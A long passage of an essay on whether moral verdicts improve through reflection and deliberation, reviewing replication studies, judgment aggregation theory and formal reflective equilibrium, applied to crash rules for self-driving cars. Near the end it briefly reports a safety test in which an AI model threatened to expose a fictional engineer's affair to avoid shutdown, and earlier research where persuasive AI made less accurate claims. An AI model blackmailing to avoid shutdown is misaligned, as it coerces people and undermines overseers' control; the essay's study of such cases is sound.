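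Participants did the puzzles either before or after judging three dilemmas. In one of these, a mother can save herself and her neighbours from enemy soldiers only by smothering her crying baby. They rated each killing from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Those who had done the puzzles first found the killings more acceptable, which the researchers took as a sign that reflection favours utilitarian verdicts. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, gives the average ratings for the original and for two later attempts:

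| Experiment | Participants compared | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues (2012) | About 90 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe (2017) | About 300 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday (2019) | About 85 | 3.54 | 3.66 |

The original difference was 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But an experiment with 90 people would detect a true effect of that size only about half the time, and the original result was barely statistically significant. Neither of the later differences was significant. Paxton and colleagues did find the effect again in 2014 with a slightly different dilemma, in what seems to have been a very small comparison. Most of Fereday's participants had seen the puzzles before, so the puzzles may not have made them think. Even so, a later attempt to find the effect also failed, according to FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*,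 an entry in an online atlas of replications.

The other experiment by Paxton and colleagues is more relevant to deliberation, because it tested whether people with time to think respond to good arguments more than to bad ones. Its 142 participants (the figure is from Sykora's *reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*) read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument resembled Singer's debunking of the footbridge verdict. It traced the disgust people feel at incest to the dangers of inbreeding, which did not arise here because the couple had used contraception. The weak argument claimed that more lovemaking would mean more love in the world. The strength of the argument made a difference only when people had extra time to think.

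*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares its title with the original paper, reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, and neither reproduced this result. Among 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor two minutes of thinking time made any difference. Among 717, the better argument had a very small effect, which was no larger when students had time to think. Two minutes alone with one paragraph is little time to reflect, though it's more than most surveys allow. If the original result were reliable, it would be the best available evidence that reflection improves verdicts, because one can tell which argument is better without having a view on incest, and a person who responds only to the better one is reasoning well.

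### Which way reflection leads

It is also unclear whether reflection makes people more utilitarian, as Greene expected. Someone may refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track because she cares little about the five, cares a lot about the rule against killing, or dislikes acting in an emergency. Her refusal alone doesn't show which reason applies. Psychologists therefore use sets of dilemmas that vary whether an action does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. They then use the CNI model to estimate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to rules and preference for inaction separately from the pattern of answers.

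*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments using the CNI model. People who thought about the reasons for their choices were more sensitive to moral rules than people who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. Thinking about reasons had no reproducible effect on sensitivity to consequences. The time people took didn't explain the result, so what they thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they thought. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research with the CNI model, describes the wider evidence as mixed and criticizes researchers' tendency to cite only the studies that link reflection with utilitarian answers.

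This is awkward for Singer, who hoped that careful thought would weaken our reluctance to push the man. But even if reflection had made everyone utilitarian, that wouldn't have vindicated him. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five would have said that people had abandoned a sound conviction because of the puzzles. We can judge whether a change in verdicts is an improvement only if we already know which verdict is right.

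Prompting people to reflect may rarely change their verdicts much. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested this on philosophical cases about knowledge and meaning, where most philosophers agree on an answer and the public doesn't. In one, Wanda reads the correct time from a station clock that, unknown to her, stopped days ago. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time, while many other people say she does. The researchers tried to get participants to think harder by making them wait at least 40 seconds, promising double pay for the "right" answer, telling them they would have to explain themselves, or giving them a math puzzle first.

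None of these made a clear difference among the 179 people in the first experiment. In a follow-up with 264 people, those who expected extra pay answered differently from the rest, but their answers were further from the philosophers' view. From five studies with more than 1,800 participants, Kneer and colleagues conclude that people make the same judgments when prompted to reflect as in an ordinary survey. The cases weren't moral, so the result may not carry over to crashes. It still suggests that a regulator won't get considered judgments from a survey by adding a timer and a request to think carefully.

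Kneer and colleagues tested only what they call thin reflection, meaning attention and effort. Some philosophers have in mind a richer activity that a short survey prompt can't provide, in which a discussion partner questions a person's answer, varies the example and draws out what the answer implies.

A verdict may also survive reflection because it was not a mistake. People are more willing to say that a manager knew about a side effect of his policy when the effect was bad than when it was good. Some researchers call this a slip that people would correct if they were more careful. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) challenges that view with three experiments designed to reduce errors, including one in which participants saw the good and bad cases together. The same dispute could arise about the Moral Machine. If people still prefer to spare the young after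 every prompt to reflect, the preference may be sound, or they may never have examined the prejudice behind it.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Even if brief reflection does little to improve ordinary people's moral verdicts, years of it might do more. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem involving a boxcar. In one, the agent diverted the boxcar. In the other, the agent stopped it either by pushing a man into its path or by pulling a lever that dropped him there. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

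The order made a large difference. People who read about diverting the boxcar first gave it an average of 3.2, slightly on the good side. Those who had just read about pushing or dropping a man gave it 4.2. As a result, whether participants thought two cases morally alike depended on which came first:

| Participants who rated the two cases alike | Diverting first | Diverting second |
|---|---|---|
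| Diverting and pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Diverting and dropping | 46% | 70% |

The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for everyone else. They were no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, who claimed expertise on these cases, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Of the ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases alike in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists the difference could be due to chance.

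Philosophers were just as sensitive to wording as other academics. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. When the outcomes were worded as deaths, 79% of philosophers and 83% of other academics chose the gamble. When the same outcomes were worded as lives saved, 32% and 43% did.

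Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others did, and fewer of them rated the two cases alike (39%, compared with 54%). But order and wording affected their answers just as much as the others' answers. In this study, reflection changed verdicts without making them more reliable.

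The wording effect could be rational if people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, since the gamble then looks better in the second version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who read the questions this way should have answered each version the same way whether they saw it first or second. Instead, those who had just seen the opposite wording split more evenly between the options.

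These results show that experts' verdicts vary in the same way as the public's, at least on these cases. This counts against setting the public's intuitions aside as untested. The results also create a problem for CREP, which discards public verdicts that change with order or wording but compares the rest with theories that philosophers built partly on their own verdicts. Randomising the order of a survey's questions, as the Moral Machine did in effect, prevents any one order from biasing the overall result, but it doesn't help individual respondents find out what they really think.

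### Asking the same person ten times

People can also give different verdicts on the same question at different times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions were repeated, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second.

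When one patient was better placed on almost every count, people nearly always gave the same answer each time they were asked. They were less consistent when the choice was hard. In one hard question, participants chose between an underweight patient who had one elderly dependant and would gain 10 years of life, and an obese patient who had no dependants and would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours. Participants split almost evenly, and on average each gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Across the three hard questions in the second study, this figure was between 86% and 88%. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six questions.

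This is much more consistent than guessing, since someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would, on average, give his more common answer about 59% of the time. But surveys usually ask once, and if a person gives his usual answer 86% of the time, two separate surveys will get conflicting answers from him about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people switched answers. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. On the question about the underweight patient, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 for their usual one. There was also no good evidence that the number of features overwhelmed them. The best predictor of switching was how close the two patients were by the person's own standards. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and added up the score for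 each patient. The smaller the gap between the scores, the more often the person switched (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability on the hard questions).

Much of this instability may therefore come from close calls. If a person thinks two patients have nearly equal claims and has to choose between them in a survey, she may choose differently next week. More reflection wouldn't necessarily help, since she may already have noticed everything relevant. Letting her choose a coin toss might help, and so might counting her answers as weak support for either patient.

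Near-ties do not explain all of the changes. The researchers fitted a model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. For simulated people who always applied a fixed rule, the figure was about 89% rather than 100%, because fitting a model to a few dozen answers introduces some error. Agreement was lower for the real participants, so they may have been changing how they weighed the features from one day to the next. A system trained on one day's answers would have differed slightly from one trained on the next day's.

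*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly over a period and looking for the ones that last. This would filter out moods and slips, but not a prejudice that a person holds throughout. Boerstler and colleagues measured changes in individuals' answers, not in the totals, so their results don't show that a large survey would give a different overall answer a week later. If individuals' changes are random, most will cancel out in the total.

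### Behind the veil of ignorance

An experimenter can change what people think about instead of asking them to think harder. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, reports seven experiments with 6,261 people. The experiments turned the veil of ignorance, which CREP's contractualist theory relies on, into an exercise. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the people in a dilemma and said what they would want. They then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma.

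In the footbridge case, a person behind the veil has five chances in six of living if someone pushes the man and one in six if nobody does. After thinking about the case this way, about 38% of participants accepted the push, compared with about 24% of those who saw only the ordinary version. The exercise also made people more willing to give a patient's oxygen to a larger number of others, to donate real money to the more effective of two charities, and to want self-driving cars to save more people. In other versions of the experiment, neither the arithmetic alone nor taking someone else's perspective in a general way could account for the effect.

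Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind got what looks like the opposite result in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). In five studies with 2,508 people, participants joined a group of four players who gathered wood from plots of land, some with many trees and some with few. They chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help mostly on the rich plots, producing the most wood overall, or help the worst-off player. People who didn't know which plot they would get chose to help the worst-off player more often than people who did.

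The two results are compatible, because the choices differ. Suppose the four players would gather 10, 20, 30 and 40 logs without help, and the assistant can add either 12 logs to the richest player's pile or 8 to the poorest player's. Behind the veil, a player would get 28 logs on average if the assistant helps the richest and 27 if it helps the poorest. Someone who only wants the highest average will help the richest. Someone who worries about ending up at the bottom, or thinks it unfair for anyone to be there, will give up one log on average so that the poorest player gets 18 instead of 10.

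The footbridge case has no such trade-off. The worst outcome is death either way, and the choice affects only whether one person or five die. Concern for the worst off therefore gives no reason to let more people die. Behind the veil you don't know who you are, but you still have to decide how to balance the total against the position of the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk did not adequately explain participants' choices, and that people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often.

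The comparison groups also differed. Weidinger and colleagues compared people behind the veil with people who knew their own plot and so had something to gain, which means their veil removed self-interest. In the footbridge case, ordinary participants had nothing to gain, and the veil gave people an imagined stake by asking what they would want for themselves. This repeats Dworkin's disagreement with Rawls about whether to consult the potential victim or the disinterested bystander. The exercise can also change little when people already agree, as they mostly did about the newborn babies.

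Weidinger and colleagues found some evidence of improvement in one respect. When players later learned which plot they had and could choose again, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep to their principle, even when changing it would have benefited them. A verdict that holds up against a person's own interest is a better candidate for a considered judgment than one that gives way. But a man on the footbridge could still object that he is the one they would push, and that reasoning behind the veil ignores this by treating everyone as having a one-in-six chance of being pushed.

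### Talking it over

In *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting in health care* (1999), Paul Dolan, Richard Cookson and Brian Ferguson reported on 60 patients from two general practices in North Yorkshire. The patients were split into ten discussion groups, each of which met twice, two weeks apart. At the start, about half of the patients wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs lower priority for treatment. By the end of the second meeting, many of them had changed their minds.

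The study had no control group, so it can't show that the discussion caused the change. The discussion may have removed a prejudice. People may have realised that addiction often begins in childhood, or that they would have to penalise skiers too. But they may also have found it awkward to condemn smokers in front of a smoker. Whether the change was for the better depends on whether patients should be held responsible for their habits, which is the question they were discussing.

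In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami compared groups' moral verdicts with those of their members. People judged dilemmas privately, then together in groups of four or five, and then privately again. The groups were more willing than their members to accept breaking a moral rule to benefit the greater number. The groups' verdicts were also more utilitarian than the ones members gave afterwards on their own, so part of the shift disappeared when people judged alone again.

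The researchers suspected that sharing a decision makes it less distressing. In a second experiment, held online, they also measured anxiety, which fell during and after the discussion. Rawls might have approved, since he wanted judges to be calm. But people may also be calm because no single person has to answer for the decision. A jury may approve a rule for sacrificing pedestrians that none of its members would have approved alone. The regulator can find this out only if she collects private answers at the end, as deliberative polls do.

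*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, examines how groups come to agree. The experiments used live audiences in two countries, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another. Each person rated how acceptable some controversial actions were and how confident they were in their ratings. They then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. Groups that agreed often included a "confident gray", someone who held a moderate view and was sure of it, alongside members with extreme views but little confidence in them. The confident grays had the most influence on the result.

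A moderate may be confident because she has thought about both sides, in which case the others were right to listen to her. But the groups might have reached the same agreement by following whoever held the middle position, and the middle position isn't always right. If one person thinks a hospital may refuse patients because of their race and another thinks it may not, someone who is confident that the hospital may discriminate a little would be a bad mediator.

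Discussion can also drive people apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, reports a study of 63 people in Colorado, in five groups from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In anonymous answers afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. In Colorado Springs, support for the treaty fell by about two points on a ten-point scale. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before.

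Agreement grew within the groups in both Boulder and Colorado Springs, but the two cities' groups can't both be right about the treaty. Growing agreement is therefore not enough to show progress, though an observer who saw only one city might have thought it was. Liberals in Boulder had mostly heard more arguments for views they already held, and people who found that everyone around them agreed had less reason to temper their views.

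Republicans and Democrats moved closer together in the mixed groups in Dallas, which suggests that mixing people who disagree can help, although the briefings and moderators may also have contributed. Organisers must also decide which differences to mix. If they balance a forum on crash rules only by party, the participants may all be able to drive, leaving no one to argue for pedestrians who can't.

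### When a persuasive case is a bad one

Fishkin, in his forums, and Paxton and colleagues, in their argument experiments, treat a change of mind as a possible sign of learning. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues give a reason for caution in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Almost 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments in which language models tried to change their views on political issues. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So the people who changed their minds the most were often responding to less accurate information.

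In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is stronger evidence of a changed mind than a click, but it doesn't show that the charity deserved the money, since an equally skilful system could have raised the same amount for a worse charity.

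This matters for anyone who uses software to brief participants or run their discussions, but a charming expert or a one-sided briefing could have the same effect. The organisers need a way to tell whether people moved because of the argument or because of how it was presented, and they could borrow one from Paxton and colleagues. A forum on crash rules could randomly assign some groups to receive the best case for ignoring age and others a deliberately weak one, then compare how far each group moved. Afterwards, the organisers would have to tell everyone what they had done, let them hear the best replies and ask them again. If the weak argument worked just as well, the regulator would have no reason to prefer the new verdicts to the old ones. The Czech students might have failed this test, since they rated the siblings' behaviour much the same whichever argument they had read.

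## Whether inconsistent verdicts can be repaired without choosing a principle first

A regulator may trust the answers from her forum on crash rules and still be unable to follow them all, because they contradict one another. She can discover this with a consistency test whatever her moral views, since if three claims can't all be true, at least one is false. But the test doesn't show which claim is false, and prejudiced answers pass it if they are consistent with one another.

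### Three groups and three claims

Suppose the members of the forum vote on three claims:

- No personal trait may decide whom a car spares.
- Age is a personal trait.
- A car should spare the young.

Anyone who accepts two of these claims has to reject the other one. The forum splits into three equal groups:

| Group | No trait may decide | Age is a trait | Spare the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore age" | Yes | Yes | No |
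| "Age is different" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Traits can count" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Support in the whole forum | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |

The "age is different" group might argue that age, unlike sex, is a stage everybody passes through. The "traits can count" group sees age as a trait like any other but thinks some traits matter. Each member's views are consistent, but the forum as a whole has endorsed a contradiction.

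The regulator can remove the contradiction by dropping any one of the claims, and each choice gives a different policy:

| Claim she drops | What the car does about age | What it does about sex and status |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the young | Ignores it | Ignores them |
| Age is a trait | Spares the young | Ignores them |
| No trait may decide | Spares the young | Still undecided |

Each repair overrules two-thirds of the forum on one claim and adopts one group's complete view. Because the groups are the same size, she has no numerical reason to prefer any of them.

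She might suspect that the groups disagree only about what "personal trait" means. If she defines it as something a person has for life, age no longer qualifies and the contradiction disappears. But the "ignore age" group could object that an old man can't help being old any more than he can help being male, and that she chose the definition to allow what they oppose. Germany's ethics commission listed age among the personal features that a car must ignore. So when she chooses a definition, she is already choosing between the repairs.

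### List and Pettit's theorem

A better way of counting the votes would not rescue her. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that no procedure can guarantee a rational collective view if it also has to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure accepts every combination of views that people could hold, provided each person's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which views, so the result stays the same if two people swap theirs.
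- Systematicity: the group's answer on a claim depends only on how people judged that claim, and the same pattern of votes produces the same answer on every claim.

A set of views is rational in their sense if it includes each claim or its negation (completeness), never includes both (consistency), and includes every claim under consideration that follows from the ones it accepts (deductive closure). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

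The forum illustrates the proof. Only the "ignore age" group thinks both that no trait may decide and that age is a trait, so two-thirds of the forum deny that both claims are true. Three statements therefore have two-thirds support: "no trait may decide", "age is a trait" and "these are not both true". Anonymity and systematicity require the forum to treat equally supported statements the same way, so it must accept all three or reject all three. It contradicts itself if it accepts them, and if it rejects them it has to say that both claims are true after rejecting each one. Requiring a larger majority doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the threshold.

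The voting system for self-driving cars avoids this problem only because it ranks outcomes and does not select principles. A group that also wants principles has to give something up, and List and Pettit describe several ways to do so.

The forum can give up universal domain and hope that discussion brings people's views closer together. Majority voting gives consistent verdicts if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, for each claim, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority's views are then those of the person in the middle. The forum's members can't be lined up this way, because whichever group stands in the middle rejects a claim that the groups at both ends accept. If people only move between the existing groups, the contradiction disappears once one group has more than half the members. Discussion might achieve that, but in Colorado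 it pushed liberals and conservatives further apart.

The forum can give up anonymity by letting one person, such as the regulator, settle any contradiction, perhaps with a right of appeal. It can also give up completeness and endorse only claims with very broad support. With three claims, the threshold has to be more than two-thirds. If all three passed, fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would have to accept all three, which is impossible if everyone is consistent. Each claim has exactly two-thirds support, so the forum would endorse nothing and the car would have no rule.

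Groups could also tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions from what they accept, but List and Pettit think the resulting views could hardly guide action. The remaining option is to give up systematicity by treating some claims as premises and deriving the rest from them.

### Deciding by premises or by conclusions

Courts already face this choice. In an example List and Pettit take from legal scholars, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. The first judge finds a valid contract but no breach. The second finds that the contract was invalid but that the defendant's conduct would have breached it. The third finds both a valid contract and a breach. If the court votes on the two premises, each passes 2–1 and the defendant is liable, but if it votes directly on the conclusion, the defendant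 is found not liable by 2–1.

The forum has the same structure. If the regulator counts votes on the principle and on whether age is a trait the principle covers, the car must ignore age, but if she counts votes on the policy itself, the car spares the young.

Deciding by premises gives her reasons that she can publish and apply to new cases. Suppose instead that she asks only about policies, and that everyone regards sex as a personal trait. Two-thirds of the forum will want cars to spare the young, and at least two-thirds will want cars to ignore sex. To justify both policies, she has to say either that age isn't a personal trait or that some personal traits may decide whom a car spares. Two-thirds of the forum reject each explanation.

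But majority votes on premises can also lead to a decision that nobody wants. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has majority support even though all three employees oppose the sacrifice. Imposing it on them would be hard to justify as respect for their opinions.

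People could also vote dishonestly. If members of the "age is different" group learned that premises would decide the matter, they could protect the policy they want by voting against the principle they believe in.

The regulator must also decide which claims to treat as premises, and List and Pettit find "no independent mark of priority" for identifying them. She could start from "spare the young" and "age is a trait" and infer that traits may sometimes decide. Or she could start from "spare the young" and "no trait may decide" and infer that age isn't a trait. The two starting points lead to different repairs, so her choice of premises settles the dispute. The original form of CREP involved a similar choice, because it kept the ethical theories fixed.

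### When a case defeats a principle

Individuals also have to make repairs when a principle they accept conflicts with their verdict on a case. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied what happens to the principle. Online participants judged several short stories. For some, the last story was about killing a patient and using his organs to save five others, which nearly everyone condemns. The rest read a story with no moral content instead. Participants then used a slider to show how far they agreed that in life-or-death situations one should always take "whatever means necessary" to save the most lives.

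People who had just judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less, by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later the difference was still 0.59, although only 67 of the 195 participants came back. In a second experiment, with a final sample of 117, the researchers asked some participants about the principle only after the delay. A randomly chosen reader of the other story would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen reader of the transplant case about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The case therefore seems to have changed people's views even when they weren't asked about the principle right away.

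The principle's wording may explain part of this. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have thought of killing an innocent person when they read "whatever means necessary". They would then have learned from the transplant case what they were agreeing to, which is useful but not quite a change of mind.

The experiments also don't show that people generally trust cases over principles. The researchers measured agreement with the principle again but never asked participants to reconsider the transplant, so participants could revise only their view of the principle. The researchers suggest that people with strong convictions might instead deny that the case falls under the principle. The "age is different" group does this by saying that a rule about personal traits doesn't cover age.

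### Judging two dilemmas together

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, showed 300 people online one or both of two boxcar cases like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's. In one case, flipping a switch diverts the boxcar towards one man and saves three. In the other, flipping a switch drops a man into the boxcar's path and saves five. People who saw both cases at once had time to flip only one switch, and could also do nothing.

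Each option fits a different principle. Someone who wants to save the most lives drops the man and saves five, while someone who thinks it is wrong to cause harm does nothing. Diverting the boxcar fits the principle that one may cause a death as a side effect but not use a person's death as a means. When people saw one case alone, 75.5% diverted the boxcar and 41% dropped the man. When they saw both, only 18.1% diverted the boxcar.

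This fall looks more dramatic than it is, because someone willing to do either had to choose one, and dropping the man saves more people. A rough calculation can separate this effect from real changes of mind. Suppose everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar. Then 41% would do either, 34.5% would only divert it, and 24.5% would do neither. If nobody changed their view when they saw the cases together, the choices should match these figures:

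| Choice when seeing both cases | Expected if nobody changed their view | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar, saving three | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37.2% |

On this estimate, nearly half of those who had accepted diverting but not dropping gave up the distinction. In repairing the inconsistency, most of them seem to have moved towards doing nothing, and a few in the opposite direction, towards saving the most lives.

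A further experiment asked people to suppose that their first choice was no longer available. Among those who had chosen to do nothing, 19 of 30 now chose to drop the man in the version that asked what they would do, and 18 of 32 did in the version that asked what they should do. Barak-Corren and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that people hold the principle against causing harm only lightly, because the question gave them no way to act on it.

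The original pattern of answers may not have been a mistake. Many philosophers defend a moral distinction between killing as a side effect and killing as a means, and a person who accepts it can consistently divert the boxcar but refuse to drop the man. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people abandon this distinction because they find it hard to put into words, or because it doesn't persuade them. If they abandon it because it is hard to put into words, judging cases together favours principles that are easy to state, which may not be the best ones.

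In the dispute about age, a participant who wants cars to spare the young but ignore sex might drop one of these views when she sees the two cases together, merely because she can't explain the difference. A regulator who presents the cases together should first explain the fair innings argument and the objections to it.

### Weighing fit, simplicity and faithfulness

Rawls didn't give a formula for when a principle should yield to a verdict. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned his method into rules that a computer can follow. A person in their model has a set of commitments, which are the claims she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores the two together on three measures:

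- Account is the fit between theory and commitments. The score falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person doesn't accept.
- Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many implications.
- Faithfulness is higher when the person keeps more of her original commitments. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

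Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. The computer finds the theory that scores best given the current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a woman starts with four verdicts: a car should ignore sex, ignore status, ignore fitness and spare the young. She regards age as a personal trait. To keep the arithmetic simple, let account be the share of her current verdicts that her theory implies, systematicity be 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness be the share of her original verdicts that she keeps. The researchers' measures are more complicated. She has three options:

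| Option | Her principles | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore age after all | No trait may decide | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Make an exception | No trait except age may decide; the young come first | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave the conflict | No trait may decide | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Each option wins under some choice of weights:

| Weights (a, s, f) | Ignore age | Make an exception | Leave the conflict |
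|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

She ignores age if simplicity matters enough, but spares the young if her starting point matters more. With the weights in the last row, she still contradicts herself in the state with the best score. Beisbart and colleagues therefore call a result a reflective equilibrium only if it has the best score and its theory and commitments are consistent with each other.

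The step-by-step process can also miss the best option. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the option of ignoring age scores about 0.96, and making an exception scores 0.875. But the computer starts by choosing a theory for her original verdicts, and with those verdicts the exception scores 0.875 and the single principle 0.85. It therefore chooses the exception. The verdicts then fit the theory, so the process stops. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that the score never falls, but not that it always finds the highest score.

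The model makes the trade-offs explicit, so a critic can see which weight to dispute. It can also show when the choice of weights doesn't matter. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights have the same best results, every mixture of those weights has them too. A regulator could test the most extreme weights that anyone seriously defends, and if they all led to the same repair, she wouldn't have to choose between them. In the example, different weights lead to different repairs, and the model doesn't establish how much a person's starting point should count.

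She also can't rely on people to reach the same equilibrium on their own. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the communities rarely settled on just a few equilibria.

### Brophy's proposal for language models

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) suggests using this method to decide how language models should behave. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed the "wide" version, which adds background theories from fields such as psychology and social science. These theories should have evidence of their own, so that people can use them to criticise both verdicts and principles.

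Brophy sees a similar structure in how companies already train models, comparing a model's original training text to unexamined moral reactions and human ratings of its answers to considered judgments. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles, then trains on AI feedback based on the same list. Brophy objects that developers use the principles to change the answers but don't systematically use difficult cases to change the principles.

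He proposes that developers draft principles with input from experts and the public, test them on cases, compare them with ethical theories and research on bias, and revise whatever seems least defensible. Software would look for contradictions between the model's answers and its principles and combine these contradictions into a coherence score. If contradictions persisted, people would review the principles.

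This is a sensible way to find problems. A company shouldn't treat its first draft of principles as infallible, and a record of repeated conflicts would show where to look for faults. But reviewers can't tell from the coherence score what to change. Brophy discusses a safety test in which the model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Developers could remove the conflict, and so improve the score, either by training the model not to blackmail people or by rewriting the principles to allow blackmail. Reviewers reject the second repair because they already know that blackmail is wrong, but they have no such shared verdict on age.

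Brophy's comparison also leaves unclear how readily the written principles should be revised. He lists them both among the moral principles, which difficult cases are supposed to test, and among the background theories that reviewers use to judge those cases. Background theories are supposed to have independent support, and a company doesn't give its list that support just by writing it. Brophy concedes that, for the model, the list is only a set of instructions, and that the designers have to do the real reflection.

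Brophy also accepts that careful reviewers could reach several coherent sets of principles. He would either compare the sets by how much they explain, how well they fit the evidence and how simple they are, or develop separate lists for different moral outlooks. The comparison requires weighting the three criteria, as in the formal model, and with separate lists someone would still have to decide which one applies. Brophy calls his technical suggestions preliminary and reports no experiment on whether they would produce better principles than current methods.

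### Looking for a neutral rule

The regulator could try to avoid taking sides by adopting a repair rule that never mentions age, such as dropping the claim with the least support. In the forum, this gives a three-way tie. Suppose instead that 40% of members would ignore age, 35% think age is different and 25% think traits can count. Support is then 60% for sparing the young, 65% for calling age a trait and 75% for the principle that no trait may decide. She drops "spare the young", and the 40% get their policy against the wishes of the other 60%. The least popular claim is always the one that the largest group rejects, so the rule favours that group even when most people oppose its policy.

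Making as few changes as possible would not help her choose a repair, because each repair drops one claim. The count also depends on how she wrote the list. If she had divided the general principle into separate claims about sex, status, fitness and age, she could give up the claim about age and keep the other three. The repair would then look like a minor correction instead of the loss of a principle, although nobody's opinion had changed.

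Choosing among the three repairs by lottery would treat every claim and every person alike, but it would give "no trait may decide" a one-in-three chance of being dropped. Dropping it would reopen the question of whether cars should favour executives over homeless people. Someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to survive would not regard the lottery as neutral on that question.

Rules like these can be impartial between people, since they don't depend on who holds which view, but they can't be neutral between moral views. Each rule assumes that something deserves trust, such as popularity, simplicity or a person's starting point. The regulator can still publish a rule before she knows which policy it will favour, as she could with CREP's list of theories. She doesn't have to settle the dispute about age first, but she has to defend her choice of what to hold fixed.

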